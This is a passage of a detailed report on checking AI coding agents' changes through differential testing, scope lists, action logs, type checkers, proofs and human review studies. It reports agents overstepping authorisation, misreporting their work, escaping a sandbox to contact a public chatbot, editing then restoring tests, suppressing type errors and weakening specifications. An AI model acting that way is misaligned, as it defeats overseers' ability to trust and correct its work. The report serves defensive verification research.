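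Other researchers found that agents' descriptions match their changes well overall. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people and scored how closely each description matched the commits it summarised. Agents averaged 0.86 and people 0.88. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with their diffs.

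Scores like these can identify a description that is wrong as a whole, but they are nearly useless for catching a small omission, since two undisclosed lines in a diff of 500 hardly affect the score. A mismatch also does not show intent, but the person deciding on the merge does not need to know whether the `preview` condition is a forgotten debugging aid or a back door, because neither belongs in the product.

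### Comparing the old version with the new

Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares what they do. This saves people from writing down the right answer for each input, because the old version's behaviour serves as the test oracle. Every difference is either something the request called for or something to investigate. For a search with 41 results, the faulty search page would give these differences.

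| Input | Old version | New version | Did the request call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page, 20 per page | 19 results, "1–20 of 41" | 20 results, "1–21 of 41" | The extra result, yes; the new caption, no |
| First page, 50 per page | 41 results, "1–41 of 41" | 20 results, "1–21 of 41" | No |
| A search server that takes 10 seconds | Gives up after 5 seconds | Shows results after 10 seconds | No |
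| Any search with `preview` set | Public documents | Private documents too | No |

The table shows all four faults only because the inputs in the left-hand column happen to expose them. With the comparison, nobody has to predict the correct result, but a person or a tool still has to supply an input that exposes the fault.

Language models can supply some of those inputs by reading the diff. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that writes tests aimed at the changed code, runs them on both versions, and has a model compare each difference in the results with the pull request's stated purpose. The tool found an unintended change to a statistics function, which the developers had merged without noticing. On the search page, a model that had read the diff would very likely try `preview`, because the word appears in the code.

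Most of the differences such tools find are intended, since people change code to change what it does. *DiffTestGen* (2026), which describes a similar tool, examined a sample of the differences it found in 70 pull requests where competing tools had found none. Most were intended, and five were regressions. The developers had already found and fixed two of the five independently, which suggests that the tool could have kept them out of the code base. A team that adopts such a tool has to expect to sort through many intended differences for each real fault.

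The sorting also depends on a trustworthy statement of intent. *Testora* uses the pull request's title, description and commit messages, all of which an agent may have written. If the description had included "add preview mode", a model could have accepted the private documents as intended. The original request is a safer standard if someone other than the agent wrote it.

Fuzzing, which sends a program large numbers of random inputs, works well with this kind of comparison. By itself, a fuzzer mostly detects crashes, and the search page does not crash. If it sends each request to both versions, it will detect the fixed page size almost immediately. For a rewrite such as vinext, the original framework can serve as the old version, but someone would have to think of making the fuzzer imitate several users sending requests at the same time.

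Random guessing is much less likely to find a behaviour that only one particular input triggers. Seven letters can form about eight billion parameter names, and trying them all at a thousand requests a second would take three months. Better fuzzers record which parts of the code have run and favour inputs that reach new ones. Some also try words from the code as inputs, which would probably find `preview` within minutes.

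Even without a fuzzer, a coverage report for the changed lines would help. It would show that no test had run the line that fetches private documents, so a reader would know where to look. This works only because the fetch is on its own line. If the same condition were part of a line that every test runs, the report would count it as covered.

### Comparing the change with the request

Scope checks look at what a change touches and need no test inputs. The simplest compares the files in the diff with those the request should affect. Others flag any new dependency (outside code the program now relies on) and any new permission, such as access to a database, a network address or stored passwords. For example, an agent asked to fix a caption should not need a new dependency or permission.

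A team can also state the limits before the agent starts. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, gave an agent based on OpenAI's Codex 40 maintenance tasks in a company's code base of more than 2,900 files. The agent did each task twice, once with only the request and once with the request and a list showing which files it could edit, could only read, had to change or had to leave alone. Another agent wrote the list from general notes on how the company maintains its software, without seeing the expected answer.

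With the list, edits to files outside the expected set fell from 56 to 22, and fully acceptable changes rose from 9 to 18 of the 40. Part of the improvement must have come from helping the agent find the right files, since it also missed fewer required edits. But unneeded edits also fell, from 29 to 9, on the 21 tasks where both versions of the agent had found at least one of the same files.

The list was only advice, so the agent could still edit a protected file, and Eun and colleagues did not test what would happen if such edits were blocked. When the list was too narrow, the agent sometimes failed to complete the task. The researchers also used a single code base, ran each task once per condition, and judged the changes by inspection instead of running the company's tests. A sensible way to use such a list is to have the build check the finished diff against it and send any file not on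 the list to a person, who may decide that the list was wrong.

A list of allowed files is too coarse to catch the unrequested changes to the search page. The agent changed `search.py` and `test_search.py`, and a reasonable list would have allowed both. A rule about permissions is more likely to catch `private=True`, because that setting gives the page access to documents it could not reach before. Catching the timeout change would require a rule about configuration values, which few teams would think to write.

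Goel and colleagues use a finer check, which undoes each change and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass without a change, either they should have covered it or the change isn't needed, and a person ought to look at it in both cases. On the search page, undoing the repair to `end` makes the new test fail. Undoing the longer timeout or the two `preview` lines changes no test result, so the method flags the two edits unrelated to the request.

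The result depends on how the tool divides up the diff. Goel and colleagues treat changes as one block if at most one unchanged line separates them. Only one unchanged line separates the `preview` lines from the repair to `end`, so their tool would have undone both together and marked the whole block as needed when the test failed. A team that wants to find small additions should undo every change separately. Even then, the extra behaviour would look necessary if the agent had written a test that requires it.

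When Goel and colleagues had a tool delete code that the tests available to the agent did not require, it removed about two-thirds of the unneeded code. But more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and about one patch in nine no longer solved its task. Asking the agent to justify each part of its diff and drop what it could not justify was more accurate, but found only about a third of the unneeded code. Either method is safer for choosing what a person should read than for deleting code automatically.

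### What the agent did along the way

A diff shows how the code changed, but not what the agent did along the way. The agent may read passwords, send data to an outside service, alter a live database, or edit a test and then restore it, as Sonnet 5.5 did in a few of Ghosh's runs. None of this changes the final code, so it can be found only in a log of the agent's actions, not by testing the code or reading the diff.

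An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 was entirely of this kind. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to work without internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but any code the agent was writing at the time could have been good.

The agent's own account of its work cannot replace the log. That same month, OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also did more than the user had authorised without checking back, and Mint adds that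 it sometimes used external tools when that was unsafe.

These accounts all rely on the Journal's report and give no rates, so we can't tell how often users would have met the problem. They do suggest that the model overstepped because it had become more persistent. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up on a difficult task, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying in scope. Because teams want persistent agents, some of the agents they use will probably overstep too.

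A log is useful only if the agent cannot edit it and it covers everything the agent can reach. A record of shell commands, for example, may show that a script ran but not what it sent over the network. Logs are long and mostly routine, so a team needs rules that pick out the few entries worth reading: connections to unfamiliar addresses, use of passwords, files opened outside the project, and tests changed and then restored. Somebody also has to be ready to act on those entries. At OpenAI, about two and a half hours passed between the alert and the end of the training run.

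## What type checkers, static analysis and proofs add

Type checkers, static analysis tools and proofs, unlike tests, can give results that hold for every input, including those nobody thought to test. But none of them establishes that a change is right in general. A type checker rules out certain misuses of values, static analysis finds faults that match a known pattern, and a proof covers only what its specification states.

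### How many faults types catch

JavaScript silently converts one kind of value into another, so a function meant to add two numbers turns 3 and the text "0" into "30". In TypeScript, Microsoft's extension of the language, a programmer can declare that both arguments must be numbers. The type checker can then, without running the program, reject a call that passes text.

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, tested two type checkers on a sample of 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. They took the code from just before each fix and added type declarations around the fault. TypeScript reported an error for 60 of the bugs, or 15%. Facebook's checker, Flow, also caught 60, and the two together caught 63. Given the sample size, each checker would probably catch between 11.5% and 18.5% of such bugs.

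For newly written code, 15% is probably too low, because most of these bugs had already survived some testing and review. The result also depends on the checker. TypeScript 2.0 would have caught only 38 of the bugs without its new, stricter checks for missing values. On the other hand, people wrote these bugs before coding agents existed. An agent that runs the type checker as it works will fix most type errors before anyone sees the diff, so the remaining faults will mostly be ones the checker cannot detect.

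Of the bugs that both checkers missed, 78% were failures to implement the specification. The search page's fixed page size is this kind of bug, and a type checker would miss it because 20 and `size` are both numbers.

*To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner, 2022) compared JavaScript and TypeScript applications on GitHub and concluded that using TypeScript does not automatically lead to fewer bugs. The TypeScript projects took about a day longer, on average, to fix a bug. But projects differ in much besides their language, so this comparison isolates the effect of types less well than Gao and colleagues' test of the same faulty code with and without types.

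### Faults with a known pattern

A typical security rule in a static analysis tool follows data from a source an outsider controls, such as a web address, to a risky operation, such as opening a file. The tool raises a warning if nothing checks the data on the way. A rule like this can find path traversal, in which a visitor asks for a file named something like `../../passwords` and receives one from outside the permitted folder. The tool can find this flaw without anyone having to think of the malicious file name first.

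Agents' code seems to contain many weaknesses that static analysis rules can find. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 that agents had written. These pull requests introduced a small set of weaknesses, including path traversal and injection, in which a program runs an outsider's text as a command. The same weaknesses recurred, so one rule can catch many instances.

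The search page's `preview` condition fits no general pattern, because the program normally fetches private documents. Fetching them is wrong here only because of the team's policy on who may see them. A tool can enforce that policy once somebody has written it as a rule, as Wynter's checker enforced her projects' rules.

### Ways round the checkers

Most of these tools let a programmer switch them off for part of the code. In TypeScript, a value declared as `any` passes every type check, and the comment `@ts-expect-error` silences the error on the next line. These features have legitimate uses, but they also give an agent a quick way to hide an error without fixing it.

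Researchers found that agents used `any` and other constructs that bypass type checks more often than people did in TypeScript pull requests. Projects still accepted the agents' pull requests more often than people's. Code can also escape checking without containing `any`, because TypeScript and Flow treat a value as `any` when they cannot infer its type. TypeScript's `noImplicitAny` setting reports these cases as errors.

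Some systems give agents explicit rules for bypassing the type checker. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. If an agent cannot remove a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a suppression comment. It marks real bugs for a person to review and gives a neutral explanation where the code is valid.

The agent in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) decides whether each static analysis warning is a real fault or a false alarm, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. The system accepts a fix only if the project builds, the warning is gone, no new warnings appear and the tests pass. Suppression also removes the warning, so if the agent mistakes a real fault for a false alarm, the fault stays in the code with no warning to reveal it.

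Rust's `unsafe` blocks raise a similar problem. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) describes agents with a tool that counts the word `unsafe` in each file so they can reduce it. The count is a rough guide, because a block can contain one line, like most of those in the Bun port, or a thousand. An agent could halve the count by merging blocks, which would leave more code unprotected.

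A team can configure its build to list every escape hatch a diff adds, then have a person approve each one. This list will often be short even when the diff is long. It should also include deleted code, since an agent can clear a warning by deleting the feature that caused it, as some of Wynter's agents did.

### A sorting function and its specification

A proof can cover more than types or known patterns, but only if the specification asks for the right thing. Suppose a team wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification could be:

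```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a statement that must be true whenever the function finishes. Here it requires that no item in the output `b` is larger than a later one. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no items out of order. Dafny would accept the function as correct, and the proof would be valid.

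One more line repairs the specification:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how many times each item occurs in a list, but not the order of the items. The output must now contain exactly the input's items. For the input [3, 1, 3], only one of these outputs meets both conditions.

| Output | In order? | Same items as the input? |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No |
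| [1, 3] | Yes | No, a 3 is missing |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes |

Any list of numbers has only one ascending order, so the two lines together completely determine the output. They do not limit how long the function takes or how much memory it uses. If the list held people sorted by surname, two people called Smith could come out in either order.

A finite proof can cover every possible list because it reasons about a general step of the program. Insertion sort, for instance, takes one item at a time and puts it in its place among the items already sorted. The proof uses a loop invariant, a claim that is true before every step. Here, the invariant is that the first k items are in order and the list still contains all the input's items. This is true at the start, when k is zero, and if it is true before a step, the step makes it true for k + 1. When k reaches the length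 of the list, the whole list is in order, however long it is.

In Dafny, the programmer or agent supplies the invariant and an automatic solver tries to confirm each step. In Lean, another language for programs and proofs, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, and a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. Both languages also let users skip a proof. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for the missing proof, and Dafny's `{:axiom}` can make the verifier accept a claim without one.

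### Reading the specification instead of the code

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an agent prove its code correct than have people review it. He expects that programmers will eventually look at AI-written code no more than they look at the machine code a compiler produces. Until now, the obstacle has been the amount of work a proof takes. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, is 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years. Language models can greatly reduce that work, and their mistakes in writing proofs do little harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

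Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, also argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a proof covers every input, so an attacker can't hide a bug behind an untested one. If the search page were required to show only documents the visitor may read, no valid proof of that property could exist while the `preview` condition was in the code, whether or not anyone knew about the parameter. This is the best argument for proofs over tests, though it depends on someone having stated the property.

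Both writers accept that the specification then becomes the hard part. A person still has to read it, which saves effort only if it is shorter or clearer than the code. For sorting, it is both, since the same two lines specify a ten-line function and a heavily optimised one of a thousand lines. De Moura also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the agent prove that its fast version always gives the same results.

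His main example is zlib, a widely used compression library that Claude converted from C to Lean with little human guidance. The central theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

Proving this one line took about 32,000 lines, according to AI Engineer's (2026) coverage of a talk on the project. The theorem also applies only to data smaller than one gibibyte, a condition the plain requirement lacks. De Moura says the AI chose that limit to make the proof easier, and that a human engineer would probably remove it. A reader who approved the theorem would have to notice the limit.

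The theorem would hold even if both functions returned the data unchanged and compressed nothing. It also covers only data that this compressor produced, whereas people often decompress files made by other programs. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, which give some evidence on both points, with the usual limits of tests.

Specifications save less reading when the requirement is a list of particular decisions. For the search page, a specification could require that the pages, taken in order, show every result exactly once, that the caption matches the rows, and that visitors see only documents they may read. Written formally, those properties would be about as long as the function, so they would not save any reading for a twenty-line diff. They would still be worth having because they would stay the same if the function grew.

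### How often specifications are wrong

People make mistakes in specifications even for small tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean. They found arguably wrong specifications for 80 of the problems, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Many specifications were too permissive, like the first version of the sorting example. In another 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning.

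Agents may also leave the specification out. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple Python problems by writing Dafny code first, a method other researchers had published. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, but 94.7% of those it accepted had no postcondition, so it had checked, for example, that they would finish but not that they gave the right answer. The agent was copying the example in its prompt, which also had no postcondition, rather than trying to cheat, but a team that saw only the word "verified" would still be misled.

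Vempaty and colleagues' system, VCG, requires each part of a program to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.8% on another. Possible causes include the translation into Rust, faulty tests and inadequate specifications. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a result of zero or more, the function can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still satisfy it.

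A team can test a specification by turning its postcondition into a small program and giving it right and wrong answers. For the sorting function, that program should accept [1, 3, 3] and reject the empty list. Vempaty and colleagues applied a set of checks, including this one, to 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed the checks.

### What agents can prove so far

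Success rates vary enormously with the task.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it must write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | A program and its specification | Missing hints for the proof | About 89% for the best model |
| Vericoding benchmark, Lean problems | A formal specification | Code and proof | 27% at release |
| CLEVER | A description in English | Specification, code and proofs | Up to 59 of 161 (37%) |
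| VeriContest, 687 of its problems | A description in English | Specification, code and proof | 7.8% |

The DafnyBench result comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which gives the original best score as about 68%. The 27% comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). The last two rows come from Sosso and colleagues and from Vempaty and colleagues, whose 7.8% was for VCG. GPT-5.5 had reached 5.5% on the same VeriContest problems, but with a different budget and procedure.

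Progress on CLEVER has been very fast, as only one of the 161 problems was solved in the original evaluation. The 37% understates what the agents can do, because CLEVER requires a specification equivalent to its own, and half of CLEVER's specifications were faulty. On problems with sound premises, the three agent systems succeeded on 75 to 96%. These figures rely on the agents' own judgments of whether their specifications were valid, and the researchers inspected only the best system's work.

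High scores like these come from small tasks. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that two earlier Dafny benchmarks consist of textbook exercises averaging 19 lines. VeriContest uses harder problems from programming competitions, which probably explains much of its low score. A team merging pull requests needs proofs about changes to a large existing program that has no specification, and none of the four benchmarks tests for that. The zlib project shows that an agent can go well beyond exercises, but de Moura himself describes zlib as simpler than a database or a distributed system.

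### Where verified systems have failed

Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything outside the verified code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that keep several servers in agreement. All three had machine-checked proofs, and the researchers found 16 bugs:

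- **Connections to the outside world (11 bugs).** One server assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. When only part of the request had arrived, the server crashed.
- **Verification tools (3 bugs).** Two of these could make the tools report an incorrect program as verified.
- **Specifications (2 bugs).** One specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice.

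The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, although unverified systems have many bugs there. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that the proofs worked where they applied. The faulty connecting parts typically had only a few hundred lines, so a team could reasonably read all of them. They are also worth testing, since the researchers' own testing tool detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

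Proving a design correct gives less protection if nobody proves that the code follows it. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in programs based on Raft, an agreement protocol that has a formal specification. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in reporting such bugs, but it is right that programmers can depart from a sound design when they write the code.

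### Whether the size of the diff still matters

A valid proof that visitors see only documents they may read gives the same certainty after a change of 10,000 lines as after one of ten, provided its assumptions still hold. The proof may be harder to write for a long change, but the team can refuse to merge the change until the agent supplies one.

The same is sometimes possible without a full proof. A compiler removes TypeScript's types when it translates the code into JavaScript to run it. *AgenticTyper* uses this to check edits that should only add types. After each edit, it translates the file and compares the result with the original. If the two match, the edit has not changed what the program does, even if it touched every line.

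De Moura claims that proof's advantage over testing grows with the size of the system, because parts that are each proved against a shared specification must fit together. That would address the main problem in *SpecBench*, where agents built features that worked individually but not together. But the guarantee covers only what the shared specification states, and most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

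A longer diff still has more room for faults in behaviour that the proofs don't cover. Proofs of the search page's three properties would expose the fixed page size, the wrong caption and the `preview` condition, but they wouldn't catch an increase in the timeout to thirty seconds or even an hour.

An agent can weaken a specification just as it can weaken a test. If it deleted the multiset line from the sorting example, the specification would accept the empty list again. The specification therefore needs the same protection as the tests, including a person who reads every proposed edit to it, no matter how much of the code goes unread.

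## How well people find faults by reading a diff

Several of the safeguards described so far depend on a person reading a test diff, an unexplained difference between two versions, or an edit to a specification, and they work only if that person notices what is wrong. We should therefore evaluate readers as we would a test suite, by measuring what share of the faults they find and how often they object to correct code.

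### Review comments and planted faults

The oldest and most favorable figure comes from Michael Fagan's 1976 study of code inspection at IBM. Inspectors found 82% of all the defects that anyone found in the product, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). They found 38 defects per thousand lines, while unit tests found 8. But few teams would now hold the long meetings that Fagan's method required, and the 82% excludes defects that nobody found.

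Modern reviewers write mostly about things other than defects. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found more comments about improving the code than about defects, which agrees with Czerwonka and colleagues' conclusion about reviews there. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises two more studies with similar results. In one, most problems found in industrial and student reviews affected how easy the code was to understand and change, not what it visibly did. In the other, of two open-source projects, reviews led to more changes of that kind than to functional repairs.

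Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from review comments because they don't know how many faults the code contained. If a reviewer comments only on a variable's name, the code may have been sound, or the reviewer may have missed a serious bug. Researchers therefore plant faults in code and count how many of them reviewers find.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, gave 28 professional developers and students a change to a small Java game. It was about 100 lines long, touched seven files and contained three planted functional faults. The reviewers had already added three features to the game to get to know its code, and their instructions were to check that the change worked correctly. Between them they had 84 chances to find a fault (28 × 3) and took 37, or 44%. The median reviewer found one of the three, in a review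 of about 13 minutes.

That is a poor result, given that the conditions were fairly favorable. The participants had just had a training session on the code, unlike most reviewers of a real pull request. But 16 of the 28 were students, and none of them would face the consequences of missing a fault.

Reviewers' expertise seems to matter more than how the team organises the review. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* describes experiments in which expertise was the best predictor of how many defects reviewers found, while changes to the process made a negligible difference. Farrag also cites a study of real projects in which modules reviewed by people without expertise in them tended to have more defects after release. This is only a correlation, since a neglected module may have both poor code and no expert reviewers.

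### What a longer diff does to the reader

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The advice goes back to a study of reviews at Cisco, published by a company that sells review software and so had a commercial interest in the results. The study was also observational, comparing changes that developers happened to submit. Long changes differ from short ones in ways besides length. They may tackle harder problems, or reach the reviewer just before a deadline.

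Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Google when they write that reviewers in industry almost always deal with very small changes. Google's practice is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether its engineers would catch fewer faults in larger changes.

Evidence from review comments is mixed on whether reviewers do worse on larger changes. Farrag cites one study in which the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files, and another in which reviewers of larger changes asked for more alterations. Reviewers may tire of long diffs, and long diffs may also give them more to complain about.

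An experiment by di Biase and colleagues can separate some of these explanations. They used a change that added a new behaviour for an enemy and reorganised existing code. Half the reviewers received it as one pull request and half as two.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
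| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Splitting the change reduced false alarms, and this was the only statistically significant difference. There was no evidence that splitting helped reviewers find faults, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Both groups read the same code in total, so the experiment tested the effect of mixing purposes in one change, not the effect of length.

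Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which people reviewed small changes significantly better than long and complex ones. One likely reason is working memory, the amount a person can hold in mind at once. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which reviewers' working memory correlated with their success at finding delocalised defects, which a reviewer can see only by connecting code in separate places. Although this finding comes from an experiment, it is a correlation, because researchers cannot assign people a better memory.

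The search page's wrong caption is a delocalised defect. The altered line, `end = start + 20`, looks harmless to the caption, and so does the unaltered `end + 1` two lines below. A reader has to put them together to see that the caption will read "1–21". This is manageable in a twenty-line diff, but many careful readers would miss the defect if the two lines were in different files, 600 lines of diff apart. *First Come First Served* also suggests that attention and memory decline during a review, and since most reviewers begin with the first file, they would read the last files least carefully.

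Agents may make this worse by combining several purposes in one change. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, classified a sample of merged pull requests and found that 39.9% of those written with Claude Code had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of those the same developers wrote without it. But many of the multi-purpose pull requests combined new code with its tests, which reviewers would want to read together.

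### How people review agents' pull requests

Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 pull requests by Claude Code, a coding agent, with 567 by developers, all from open-source projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the developers'. They merged 54.9% of the agent's accepted pull requests exactly as submitted, compared with 58.5% of the developers'. So in early 2025, when Claude Code was new, people corrected its accepted pull requests about as often as their own.

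That leaves about 214 agent pull requests that somebody revised before merging, and 47.7% of those revisions fixed bugs. This implies that about one in five of the merged agent pull requests had a bug fixed between submission and merging (0.451 × 0.477 ≈ 0.22). A team that merged them all on arrival would have accepted those bugs. We can't credit all the fixes to reading, though, because a failing test or a quick trial of the program may have exposed some of them.

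People may read a pull request closely without leaving review comments. In a larger study, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found review comments, including those by bots, on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests (22%). In 6,337 of the 6,819, however, the developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result. That person could have read every line and told the agent what to change without leaving a comment. Farrag also cites a comparison in which the median pull request had no comments on its code, whether an agent or a person had written it.

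Cynthia and colleagues give two counts of the pull requests in which people changed the agents' code before merging, 1,653 (24%) and 4,339 (64%), which can't both be right. Their figures on automated checks are more worrying than the missing comments. Core developers, defined as the top fifth by past activity in their project, merged 11.2% of their agent pull requests without running any checks. Peripheral developers, meaning everyone else, merged 19.1% of theirs that way. Some of those changes may have been neither tested nor read.

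When people do comment on agents' code, they mostly write about the same things as before. In a sample of comments by core developers, 52.8% were about how easy the code would be to maintain and 24.9% were about functional faults. For peripheral developers, the figures were 59.3% and 18.3%. Farrag mentions another study in which correctness was the most common theme, but that study used different categories and had a language model label the comments.

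### Why plausible code is hard to judge

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change won't work. Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that this requirement disappears when an AI wrote the change and it has already passed its tests. The reviewer can approve it, wrongly believing they understand it, and no failure will reveal the mistake. Psychologists have found that people tend to overrate their understanding of how things work, even can openers and sewing machines, and that the least skilled are especially prone to overrate their own abilities.

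Spinellis also thinks faults in AI-written code are harder to see. A human programmer may slip, forget something or misread the specification, and a colleague who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing. A language model writes whatever is most likely to come next, so even its faulty code tends to look right. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little, adds to the problem. It leads people to accept wrong suggestions, such as the fixed 20 on the search page, and to overlook what the system left out, such as a test for other page sizes.

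Spinellis bases this on general psychology and on studies of automation in other fields, not on data about code review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that is closer to code review. In it, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers made sure the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the checks participants had to run before handing over their work. The instructions said these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

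They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Spinellis's account of people who misjudge their own understanding.

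Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each attempt failed.

| What the participant did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Resolved the defect | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without a targeted check. The biggest drop-off comes early, when people check something but not something relevant to the defect. One task was to work out a member's bill from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work did not necessarily reveal this. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed it. A test with an approved charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave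 a balance of zero, exposed the defect.

The 39% is an average over very different faults. Participants caught 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in the billing task, so a different choice of tasks could have given almost any average in between. The experiment also doesn't show that AI-written code is harder to review, because nobody reviewed human-written code for comparison. Reviewers of the Java game did about equally badly on faults that had nothing to do with AI, but the two experiments are too different to compare closely.

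These defects had all passed a set of checks, so we can apply the result to the earlier example, in which 70 correct patches and six wrong ones passed the tests. If a reader caught 39% of the six and never rejected a good patch, fewer than four wrong ones would remain, and the chance that an accepted patch is correct would rise from 92% to 95%. On a payment system, even a gain of three percentage points could easily be worth the time spent reading.

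### Whether approval has become a rubber stamp

The evidence is mostly against Monperrus's complaint about careless approval, if he means that reviewers stop looking at agents' code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated, varying which parts between participants. Participants looked at labelled code longer, up to 60% longer when it was more complex, and scanned it about as closely as the rest.

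This experiment isolates the effect of the label well, because the code was the same with and without it. It doesn't show whether the extra time helped participants find faults, because Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many were found. People in a laboratory with an eye tracker in front of them may also read more carefully than they would at work. Still, He and colleagues found something similar in a company's records, where AI-authored pull requests drew slightly more human comments than comparable ones.

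Dissanayake's participants made an extra check in 65 of 71 cases, but the problem was their choice of check. Someone who reruns the supplied example and looks over a tidy function feels reassured but has learned very little, and an observer would find it hard to tell this from a real review. Time spent is a better sign of a real review than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

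Reviewers may check an AI's work less closely after a run of good work. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people who described checking an AI's work closely at first and then letting it work on its own. In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. If the effect is real, better agents could make the problem worse, because they would give reviewers longer runs of correct work.

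Feedback may help. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They did not check more often, but more of their checks addressed a real risk. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from suspecting a trap. A team could give its own reviewers similar feedback by occasionally planting a fault in a change, blocking that change from being merged, and recording who notices. This would apply mutation testing to reviewers and measure how often they catch faults in the team's own code.

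Giving reviewers an AI-written review to start from is a more popular remedy, but the evidence for it is discouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which such reviews changed where expert developers looked. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they were neither faster nor more confident.

### Judging examples instead of code

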